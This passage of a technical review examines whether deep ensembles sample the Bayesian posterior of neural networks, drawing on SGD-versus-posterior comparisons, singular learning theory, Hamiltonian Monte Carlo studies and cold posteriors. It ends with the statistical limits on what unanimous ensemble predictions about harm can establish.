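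The correlation also held for convolutional networks on clothing images, but less tightly, which may be due to the expectation-propagation approximation. Adding max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch) to these networks made the best function found more probable, both in the posterior and under training. The match was reasonable to fairly good on the film reviews and the ionosphere data. On digits, the match was tighter with larger training sets.

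Mingard and colleagues call the remaining discrepancies second-order effects. With the optimiser Adam and the classification loss, mean error on the digits rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the common functions then had nearly the same frequencies as at batch size 128. The optimisers Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar frequencies, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. The posterior is the same in all these runs, so at most one setting can match it exactly.

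### How much the match proves

Comparison with $10^{-30}$ makes the two methods seem to agree more closely than they do. Any two methods that get 98% of the digits right will concentrate on the few strings close to the correct one, making those strings enormously more probable than an average string. A stricter test compares only the common functions, whose probabilities under the two methods can differ by a factor of several.

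The hundreds of functions on which the methods agree are also not independent confirmations. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are approximately independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images predicts how often a combination of errors occurs. If ten images are hard and the other ninety are easy, ten error rates determine the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations of errors on the hard images, and two methods that agree on those rates will agree on every combination. This still shows that trained networks and posterior samples misclassify the same images about equally often, but it is much less than agreement on whole functions over all possible images.

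The test images all came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not include unfamiliar inputs, where hypotheses that fit the training data differ most. Enlarging the test set is also difficult, because doubling it roughly squares the number of networks that have to be trained.

The evidence is also limited for rare functions, because a million runs cannot measure a probability far below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues could therefore only conjecture that training avoids high-error functions as strongly as the posterior does. Their counts suggest a possible difference between the two. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws but 97.70% of the training runs, so about 23,000 of the million trained networks computed functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws.

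The difference became large with 20% of the training labels randomised and a test set of 50 images. Functions found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mean test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior. Training therefore reached most of the posterior's probability mass, but most runs ended at functions with very little of it. Noisy labels are common in practice, so this case is not unusual.

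The posterior in these comparisons is an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite Monte Carlo work on finite networks that found larger differences. They also sampled functions from the neural-tangent-kernel description of training, which makes the same assumption about width, and these functions covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. The experiments are good evidence that the prior over functions explains why trained networks generalise at all, but weaker evidence that functions appear in an ensemble in the same proportions as in the posterior.

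### The posterior weight of a region

Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. The theory describes how the posterior divides its probability among regions of weight space. The posterior density at $w$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples. Let $L$ be the lowest loss in a region. At weights with loss $L + c$, the exponential term is $e^{-nc}$ times its value at the minimum, so the region's probability comes mainly from weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of $L$.

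How much room these weights take up depends on the shape of the region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the volume of weights within $c$ of the minimum as $V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$ for small $c$. Substituting $c = 1/n$ gives

$$\text{posterior weight of the region} \;\approx\; e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient and measures the region's effective dimension. With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with loss below $c$ form a disc whose area is proportional to $c$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. When the loss curves upwards in all $N$ directions, $\lambda = N/2$, and flat directions lower it.

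The two factors in the formula can favor different regions. Suppose a simple region has $\lambda = 10$ and a complex one has $\lambda = 12$ but a loss lower by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, the complex region's better fit multiplies its relative probability by $e^{10}$, but its smaller volume divides it by $10^8$, so the simple region is about 4,500 times as probable. The two are equally probable at roughly 20,000 examples, and at 40,000 the complex region is more than $10^8$ times as probable.

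Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had used the corresponding formula for a minimum without flat directions. They approximate its contribution to the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, by

$$\exp\Big\{-\Big(C(w_0) + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{p} \ln(h_i/\alpha)\Big)\Big\},$$

where $C(w_0)$ is the total penalised loss at the minimum, $h_1, \dots, h_p$ are the curvatures in the $p$ directions of weight space, and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. The sum penalises narrow minima. Because $C$ adds up the loss over all examples, the curvatures grow in proportion to $n$, and the sum contributes the factor $n^{-p/2}$, as in Watanabe's theory with $\lambda = p/2$.

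Smith and Le proposed that training favours minima with high evidence. A gradient computed from a small batch contains random error, which can move the weights out of a narrow minimum more easily than out of a broad one. They estimated the scale of this noise as about $\eta n/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of training examples and $B$ is the batch size. Too little noise leaves the network in narrow minima and too much keeps it out of deep ones, so an intermediate batch size should be best, and it should be proportional to $\eta n$.

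They tested the prediction on digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. Test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the size of the training set above about 20,000 examples.

These results support a balance between depth and breadth, but accuracy is an indirect measure of how often training reaches each minimum. If noise were equally strong in all directions and at the right level, training for long enough would make the weights a posterior sample. But batch noise is stronger in some directions than others and changes with the weights. The effect of batch size is also inconsistent. With squared error, Mingard and colleagues found that larger batches led to better generalisation.

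Later researchers have applied singular learning theory to trained networks by treating the neighbourhood of the trained weights as its own small Bayesian model. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use the method on networks trained to model physical systems and describe this extension of the theory as a proposal. Sampling around a solution can show the shape of the region that training reached, but not how often training would reach that region from another starting point.

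### Volume and basins of attraction

The share of ensemble members that end in a region depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads there. The basin can include large areas where the network fits the data badly and which therefore have almost no posterior probability.

An invented example shows how an ensemble can split evenly between two families of functions when the posterior favors one of them 90:10. The model has one weight, and its prior and starting value are both uniform between −1 and 1. Weights from −0.95 to −0.05 (family A) and from 0.4 to 0.5 (family B) all fit the data perfectly. Family A's range is nine times as wide, so it has 90% of the posterior. The loss has a ridge at 0 between the two ranges and rises again beyond them. Gradient descent therefore moves every weight that starts below 0 into A and every weight that starts above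 0 into B, and half of the ensemble members end in each family.

On an input where the families give different answers, five posterior samples would all agree 59% of the time, but five ensemble members would all agree only 6% of the time, so the ensemble is too uncertain. It would be too sure if the families had equal posterior probability and 90% of the starts led to A. Its members would then all agree 59% of the time, compared with 6% for posterior samples.

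Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic reason to expect closer agreement in practice. If volumes vary over many orders of magnitude, a function with a vastly larger volume will probably also have a larger basin, whatever the details of the optimiser. This argument is plausible for ratios such as $10^{20}$ to 1, but it gives little assurance for a ratio of 9 to 1. Small ratios matter here because the posterior is uncertain about an input only when hypotheses that disagree about it have comparable total probability. In the example, the ensemble is off by a factor of 1.8 for A and 5 for B, both within the factor of ten that counted as close agreement on the digits.

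Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior, and they show how the two can differ even inside a single valley. In their example, the loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and the starting points follow a standard Gaussian. After gradient descent has run for time $t$, the variances in these directions are $e^{-2t}$ and $e^{-8t}$. They differ by a factor of about 400 at $t = 1$, and the factor keeps growing. A posterior with a broad prior would have variances in the ratio 4 to 1.

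They find a weaker version reasonable, in which training is fair between valleys though not within them. The one-weight example violates that version too, so whether it holds in practice depends on real loss surfaces. In their experiments, networks they deliberately trained to generalise badly on CIFAR-10 photographs occupied smaller volumes than normal ones, as the weaker version predicts. They estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the small language model Pythia 31M from its starting distribution at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, but do not know how accurate such estimates are. They suggest testing the hypothesis directly by measuring the probability of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour.

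### Random draws against gradient descent

Another test, "guess and check", doesn't rely on basins. It draws random weights until a set of them fits the training data. That set is an exact sample from the posterior whose likelihood is 1 for weights that fit the data and 0 for all others. If training approximates sampling from this posterior, trained networks should generalise about as well as networks found by guess and check.

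The first results conflicted. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached the opposite conclusion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) says that Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation. Peleg and Hein's tests used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guessing soon becomes impractical with more. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate the volumes on larger datasets. In many cases, typical weights that fit the training data did as well as those found by highly optimised SGD.

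Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, about 76,000 of them in the base model, so that volume becomes a count of networks. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It steers the walk away from combinations with high estimates until it visits all of them about equally. The estimates then give the relative counts, including those for networks far too rare to guess. For the base model on ten-class digits, the typical test accuracies were:

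| Training examples | Random fitting weights | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of training shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 for full-batch gradient descent, and from 27 to 7 for SGD. It also shrank for most of their other networks, on digits and clothing, although in several cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

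The trend looks different as a ratio of errors. The random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Equal average accuracy would not prove that the two methods sample alike, because they could still be wrong on different inputs. But a persistent gap in accuracy shows that they differ, and every network tested still had a gap at 600 examples.

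Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that the gap can be permanent. Their model is a product of weight matrices, and its task is to recover a large low-rank matrix, one whose entries are all generated by a few patterns, from a limited number of linear measurements. As the model gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until its answers are no better than those of random weights that ignore the data. In a product of two matrices, this happens because every entry is a sum of many independent random terms. As the number of terms grows, the entries approach independent Gaussians, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the matrix. Gradient descent from small starting weights, by contrast, tends towards low-rank solutions and recovers the matrix well.

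Alexander and colleagues prove that adding layers, by contrast, improves guess and check, up to perfect recovery, when the layers are linear and the Gaussian prior is suitably normalised. In the wide, shallow case, though, the prior is badly misspecified, and training succeeds because it does not sample the posterior.

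## Deep ensembles compared with long-run posterior sampling

Mingard and colleagues had to replace the posterior of a finite network with that of an infinitely wide one, and most of the guess-and-check experiments used very small training sets. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, took a more direct approach that required much more computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posterior of an ordinary image classifier, then measured how closely a deep ensemble reproduced the posterior's predictions. Researchers still use HMC as a reference, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats it as the "gold standard" for judging ensembles.

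### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape with height

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

so low ground has high posterior density. A particle that only rolled downhill would stop at the bottom of a valley, as training does. HMC lets the particle slide without friction, so it runs past the bottom and up the other side, and gives it a new random push before every slide. One iteration has three steps:

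1. Draw a random momentum $m$, with an independent standard Gaussian value for every weight.
2. Simulate the slide in many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each one applies half of the downhill force, moves the weights, and applies the other half: $m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, then $w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m$, then $m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$.
3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12 \lVert m \rVert^2$ before and after the slide. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}})$. Otherwise keep the old weights and count them again as the next sample.

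A perfect simulation would conserve the energy and accept every move. The third step corrects for the error that finite step sizes introduce, so the chain of samples converges to the posterior. The intractable denominator $p(D)$ cancels in the comparison, so the procedure never needs to compute it.

A model with one weight shows why the slides should be long. If the posterior is a standard Gaussian, a slide of duration $t$ takes the weight from $w$ to $w\cos t + m \sin t$, where $m$ is a fresh Gaussian draw independent of $w$. After $t = 0.1$ the weight has barely changed. After a quarter turn, $t = \pi/2$, it equals $m$ and no longer depends on $w$.

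Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each slide by this rule, assuming that the prior determines the scale of most weights in a large network. With their prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, one slide took 70,248 steps. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes as much computation as one training epoch (one pass through the data). With larger steps, a slide would take less computation but be less accurate. In a test on the same network, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% at a step size of $10^{-5}$ to 12.5% at $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

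### How close the ensemble came

Izmailov and colleagues used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections, and 40,960 training photographs from CIFAR-10. They dropped two standard practices that have no clean Bayesian interpretation. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, and did not use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. Each sample took about an hour on 512 specialised processors, and the whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million training epochs.

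The comparison ensemble had 50 networks, each trained for 500 epochs on the same images, so it needed about 1/2,400 of the computation used for HMC. Izmailov and colleagues selected a weight decay for the ensemble that corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, half the variance they used for HMC. This difference probably matters little, since HMC performed well over a wide range of prior variances.

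They compared the averaged predictions in two ways. *Agreement* is the share of test images on which two methods give the same label the highest probability. *Total variation* also takes the other probabilities into account. For predictions $\hat p$ and $p$ on $n$ test images it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac12 \sum_{j} \big|\hat p(y=j \mid x_i) - p(y=j \mid x_i)\big| .$$

If HMC gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, and the ensemble gives 90% and 10%, both predict cat, but the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.2.

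The table also covers three other methods. The variational inference used here gives each weight an independent Gaussian. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is a sampler that needs little compute and works by adding noise to ordinary training steps. Cyclical SGHMC refines it with momentum and a learning rate that rises and falls. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which contains the test photographs degraded by effects such as noise and blur at five intensities.

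| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
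| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

In the HMC row, agreement and total variation compare one chain with the other two combined, to show how much difference to expect between runs of the same sampler. On clean images, the ensemble's top prediction matches HMC's almost as often as the chains' top predictions match each other, but its total variation from HMC is about 55% higher. On corrupted images, the ensemble does clearly worse than the HMC chains on both measures.

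Two classifiers that are each right on nearly 90% of images would agree on about 80% of them if their errors were independent. The ensemble and HMC agree on 91.5%, so their errors overlap heavily. Since the ensemble is right on only 88.5% of the images, it must give the same *wrong* label as HMC on at least 3% of them, or about a quarter of its errors. If HMC represents the posterior well, better sampling would not correct those errors.

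Wilson and Izmailov's claim that deep ensembles approximate the posterior average holds up fairly well on clean images. Ensembles are much closer to HMC than a single network is. They are also closer than variational inference, although researchers usually call variational inference Bayesian and not ensembles. They are about as close as SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles have lower total variation than SGLD on clean images, but SGLD is slightly ahead in their table.

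Methods closer to HMC did not always have more reliable confidence. HMC was right more often than its predicted probabilities implied. The ensemble was more confident than HMC, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

### Why HMC did worse on corrupted images

HMC classified 70.9% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble. This was surprising because researchers often recommend posterior averaging for inputs unlike the training data. Averaging 720 posterior samples was no more accurate than using one trained network.

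Although HMC was weak at classifying familiar objects in degraded pictures, it was still good at recognising that an image didn't belong to any of its classes. Izmailov and colleagues checked how often a random CIFAR-10 test image received a more confident prediction than a random photograph of a house number. The figure was 88% for HMC and 85% for the ensemble. When they used images from CIFAR-100 instead of house numbers, which look more like the training data, the figures were about 86% and 85%.

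Izmailov and colleagues first attributed it to the quality of the individual samples. Far more weight settings lie some distance from a peak of the posterior than at the peak, so a typical posterior sample fits the training data less closely than a trained network does. Averaging the samples' predictions makes up for this on clean images, but apparently not on corrupted ones. They found the same effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. A trained network was right nearly 60% of the time when heavy random noise was added to the test images, while a single HMC sample was right only about 20% of the time.

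Later in 2021, Izmailov and other co-authors gave a more specific explanation, based on weights that the training data leave undetermined. Such weights keep their prior spread, as $w_1 - w_2$ did in the two-weight model. In the digit images, for example, the corner pixels are always zero, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to them. When noise makes those pixels nonzero at test time, the random weights affect the prediction. If 100 such pixels take the value 1 and the prior variance is 1/5, a hidden unit connected to them receives noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. In a trained ensemble, weight decay shrinks the same weights towards zero, so the nonzero pixels hardly affect its members' predictions.

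In a linear classifier with two classes, averaging over enough samples would remove most of the damage from symmetric noise. The average would be less confident but would still favor the same class. In a deeper network, the noise passes through nonlinear units, so it may not cancel.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that large networks generally have undetermined weights. They approximate the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian, whose variance equals the prior variance in every direction of weight space that leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged. This is harmless if moving in that direction leaves the whole function unchanged, but it is a problem if the function changes on other inputs, as it does with the corner pixels.

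When Izmailov and colleagues sharpened the posterior on digits by raising its density to the power 1,000, HMC withstood noise about as well as ordinary training. This result is compatible with both explanations, because sharpening moves the samples closer to the peak and, since it applies to the prior as well as the likelihood, also reduces the variance of undetermined weights a thousandfold. Changing the prior variance alone did not close the gap. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, although a narrower prior also restricts the weights that the network needs.

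If the chains did sample the posterior, the ensemble did better on corrupted images because it differed from the posterior. In that case the problem is the prior, which lets a weight on a pixel that is empty in every training image vary as much as any other weight.

### Whether the chains reached the posterior

Lucius Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the HMC chains did not sample the posterior properly, citing their poor generalisation as evidence. He expects true posterior samples to generalise at least as well as trained networks, because simple functions occupy so much of weight space.

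HMC generalised poorly only on corrupted images. It was more accurate than both the ensemble and the single network on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it also performed better on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB film reviews. Bayesian updating does not guarantee the best predictions when the prior is wrong for the inputs. HMC's results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that the sampling failed.

Bushnaq's stronger evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues' published convergence checks. The statistic $\hat R$ compares a quantity's variance across all chains pooled to its average variance within a single chain, and values near 1 mean that the chains cover the same range. About 91% of the values for predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 were below 1.1. Most weights also had low values, but some had very high ones, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space. Bushnaq objects that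 the posterior is a distribution over weights, so agreement in predictions can't make up for poor mixing in weights. He suspects that the chains jump between regions too quickly and spend too much time in small regions that generalise badly.

Some of the disagreement in weights is harmless, because reordering the hidden units in a layer does not change the function. A layer with 16 units has about $2 \times 10^{13}$ orderings. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives all these orderings equal probability, so the posterior consists of many identical copies. A chain that explores one copy thoroughly draws functions in the correct proportions. Two such chains in different copies can have very different averages for a particular weight, and hence a large $\hat R$, while making the same predictions.

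Kobialka and colleagues describe other symmetries. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the function unchanged. Among these equivalent settings, a Gaussian prior favours those with weights of balanced size. In their experiments on a regression task, the distribution of a given weight differed from chain to chain in a small network. In a larger network, the distributions from different chains overlapped and were much closer to the prior, although the two networks performed about equally well.

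The mechanism that Bushnaq proposes also seems unlikely. For any two regions A and B, the accept-or-reject step makes moves from A to B as frequent in the long run as moves from B to A. If A holds nine times as much probability as B, a chain that often jumps between them will spend nine times as long in A. The danger is that chains hardly ever cross, in which case their starting points determine how many samples come from each region.

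The published checks would reveal chains that differ from one another, but not a region that all the chains have missed. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could contain most of the posterior probability. In *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, Yallup (2026) gives an example with a known answer, in which a narrow spike holds 90% of the probability and a broad slab around it holds the other 10%. A standard method that moves a population of samples gradually from the prior to the posterior missed the spike in every dimension he tested. Yet its effective sample size, a common measure of quality, was large.

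The HMC chains also show signs of incomplete mixing, even in their predictions. Where only two labels are plausible, averages over 240 and 480 independent samples should typically differ by no more than about 0.03. The average total variation between chains was 0.074, which suggests that successive samples were strongly correlated or that the chains covered somewhat different functions. The $\hat R$ threshold of 1.1 is also lenient, because with three chains of this length it allows the chain averages to scatter by more than a quarter of the spread of individual samples.

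Other checks were more reassuring. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one long chain. In a small regression problem, two independent chains gave almost identical predictions. HMC's accuracy on corrupted images varied by only about one percentage point between runs, so chance differences between chains can't explain its six-point deficit. Sampling error could explain it only if all three chains shared the same fault.

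### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues had argued in 2020 that the standard posterior is a poor guide to prediction. They compared distributions of the form

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior and a lower "temperature" $T$ concentrates the probability around its peaks. At $T = 1$ their Bayesian networks did worse than a single trained network, and colder posteriors did much better. They suspected that the usual Gaussian prior was to blame.

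Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code, they sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at two temperatures. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without augmentation. They also ran HMC on the IMDB film reviews at six temperatures, and $T = 1$ gave the best test accuracy and likelihood.

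Augmentation could produce the effect because the network is trained on many versions of each image while the likelihood counts only one. The data then contain more information than the likelihood accounts for, and a sharper posterior is a reasonable correction. This explanation weakens the case against the Gaussian prior. When Izmailov and colleagues replaced that prior with a logistic prior or a mixture of two Gaussians on the film reviews, accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the distribution of individual weights does.

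The dispute remains open for networks as people usually train them, because augmentation is standard for images and the HMC runs did not include it. Colder posteriors also helped on the noisy digits, where augmentation was not used and so cannot explain the improvement.

### Sampling around each member

An ensemble may lack the posterior's spread around each peak, which a single trained network can't represent. Hoffmann and Elster proposed adding this spread by turning each member into a narrow Gaussian. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of adding this spread on photographs, film reviews and molecular properties. The first fits a Gaussian to the path that the weights take when training continues at a constant learning rate. The second derives a Gaussian for the last layer from the curvature of the loss, and the third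 transforms that Gaussian into a more flexible distribution.

They trained 30 networks for each task and architecture and combined them at random into ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. All three additions generally improved a single network. But with 10 members, plain ensembles were generally better than enriched ones on test data similar to the training data, and with 20 they beat almost every enriched version, with some small exceptions on the molecules. The enriched ensembles kept a very small advantage in detecting inputs from a different source.

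Jordahn and colleagues checked several possible reasons. Drawing more than 200 samples from the enriched ensembles made no difference. When they used validation data to set each member's weight, the weights came out almost exactly equal. This doesn't show that the peaks have equal posterior probability, because the procedure chooses weights that predict well, not weights that match the posterior. Shrinking the Gaussians helped in nearly every case they tried, so the added spread was too wide for a large ensemble. Tuning each member separately may be part of the cause, since averaging the predictions of well-calibrated models can make the result underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues also call their approximations fairly crude, so their results are stronger evidence against these particular additions than against the true posterior.

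More flexible samplers have since given better results. In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) start a separate sampler from each trained member and let it explore the surrounding region. The samplers use noisy gradients from small batches, so they need far less computation than HMC. They set the step sizes for different layers using gradient statistics that the optimiser collected during training. On CIFAR-10, the best version was 91.6% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the plain ensemble, and it assigned higher probability to the test labels. It also improved on the ensemble in two regression tasks, on Fashion-MNIST, and with a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

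A sampler can follow the shape of the loss around a member, which may explain why it helps where a fixed Gaussian did not. Diversity also seems to matter. A version that relearned its step sizes while sampling gained less, and Schlager and colleagues found that its chains had come to use very similar geometry. The comparison may slightly favour the samplers, because the reported scores are the best from a range of step sizes. The method also inherits any bias in how often training finds each region, since the samplers start from the trained members.

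Good predictions appear to need only a modest number of starting points. Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains on small networks to map the posterior in detail, but the probability that the chains' combined predictions gave to test data stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. They take this as a sign that sampling can characterise such a posterior in practice. As with HMC, and for the same reason, this result can't rule out a region that every chain misses.

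Better evidence on that point now exists for very small networks. Yallup sampled the posteriors of networks with 528 to 1,280 weights on five classification tasks, using four different algorithms. One was a self-tuning form of HMC, and two others moved populations of samples from the prior to the posterior along different paths. Test scores were nearly identical, except that the fourth algorithm did slightly worse on two tasks. The two population methods also gave closely matching estimates of how the marginal likelihood changes with the activation function. Yallup also searched these posteriors for a hidden region like the spike in his test problem and found no sign of one. Nobody has yet made an equally thorough check on a network the size of ResNet-20.

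## What agreement among ensemble members shows

How closely deep ensembles sample the posterior is still uncertain, but suppose they sample it perfectly. Ten networks, each an independent sample from the posterior, all predict that a proposed action would not cause harm. Their agreement limits how much posterior probability can plausibly belong to networks that predict harm. Whether they are right also depends on how well the posterior describes the world.

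### What unanimous samples rule out

Let $p$ be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that predict harm. One sample misses all of them with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent samples do so with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For ten networks the limit is about 26%. If the share of networks that predict harm were larger than that, fewer than one ensemble in twenty would unanimously predict safety. For large $N$ the limit is close to $3/N$.

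Hoeffding's inequality applies more broadly, to any $N$ independent draws of a number between 0 and 1, but gives a weaker limit here. The chance that the average of the draws falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20 / (2N)}$, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

| Members, all predicting safety | Limit from unanimity | Limit from Hoeffding |
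|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% |

One hundred unanimous samples give a 3% limit, but establishing the same limit with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1,700 samples. The inequality is weaker because its margin must also hold when the true share is near one half, where samples vary most.

Real networks usually give a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. Suppose the highest probability from any of the ten is 1%. By the same argument, hypotheses that give more than 1% make up at most 26% of the posterior, with 95% confidence. Those hypotheses might all give a probability of 100%, so the posterior average probability of harm could be as high as 27%.

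The limit also assumes that nobody chose the action because it passed the test. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and for each one hypotheses with 26% of the posterior probability predict harm, about 50 actions will on average get unanimous approval, and an agent that searches for approved actions will find them.

### A truth with little posterior probability

None of these limits apply to the world. In the earlier heron example, ten perfect samples nearly always agreed on the wrong answer because the hypotheses that gave it held 99.9% of the posterior. Similarly, if the true hypothesis predicts harm but has only 0.1% of the posterior, and all the others predict safety, it would take about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including the true one.

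Finding it wouldn't change the average much either, since even the exact posterior average gives harm a probability of only 0.1%. More samples help only if the decision rule gives weight to a very small minority of them.

### The error that averaging leaves

The same limitation applies to numerical predictions. On a given input, let $y$ be the correct answer and $\bar f$ the posterior average. Member $m$ predicts $\bar f + d_m$, where the deviations $d_m$ are independent and have mean zero and variance $v$. The shared error is $b = \bar f - y$. An average over $N$ members is therefore off by $b + \frac1N\sum_m d_m$. When this is squared, the cross terms have expectation zero, which leaves

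$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{N}.$$

A single member has an expected squared error of $b^2 + v$. Averaging removes the individual part and leaves the shared part unchanged.

Taking averages of $b^2$ and $v$ over many inputs, let $\sigma^2 = b^2 + v$ and let $\rho = b^2/(b^2+v)$ be the shared fraction. The formula becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

If the errors average to zero over the inputs, $\rho$ is also the correlation between two members' errors. With $\rho = 0.6$, ten members reduce the squared error to $0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64$ of a single member's. Ten members with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 0.10. The ensemble therefore reduces squared error as much as $1/0.64$, or about 1.6, members with uncorrelated errors would.

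| Error correlation $\rho$ | 5 members are worth | 10 members | 100 members | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Independent samples from a posterior can have correlated errors. The samples are independent *given the data*, but the data and the prior fix the centre of the distribution they all come from. In the earlier one-weight model, a noisy observation of 2 gave a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/2. If the weight is really 0 and the noise added 2 to the observation, every sample comes from a distribution centred at 1, which is too high. Over many such experiments, when one sample's error is positive, the others' errors tend to be positive too, because the same noise shifted them all.

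This happens even when the prior and the likelihood are correct. The truth then behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so its squared distance from the posterior mean, $b^2$, equals $v$ on average, and $\rho$ is 1/2. Averaging infinitely many exact posterior samples therefore reduces expected squared error only as much as averaging two members with uncorrelated errors.

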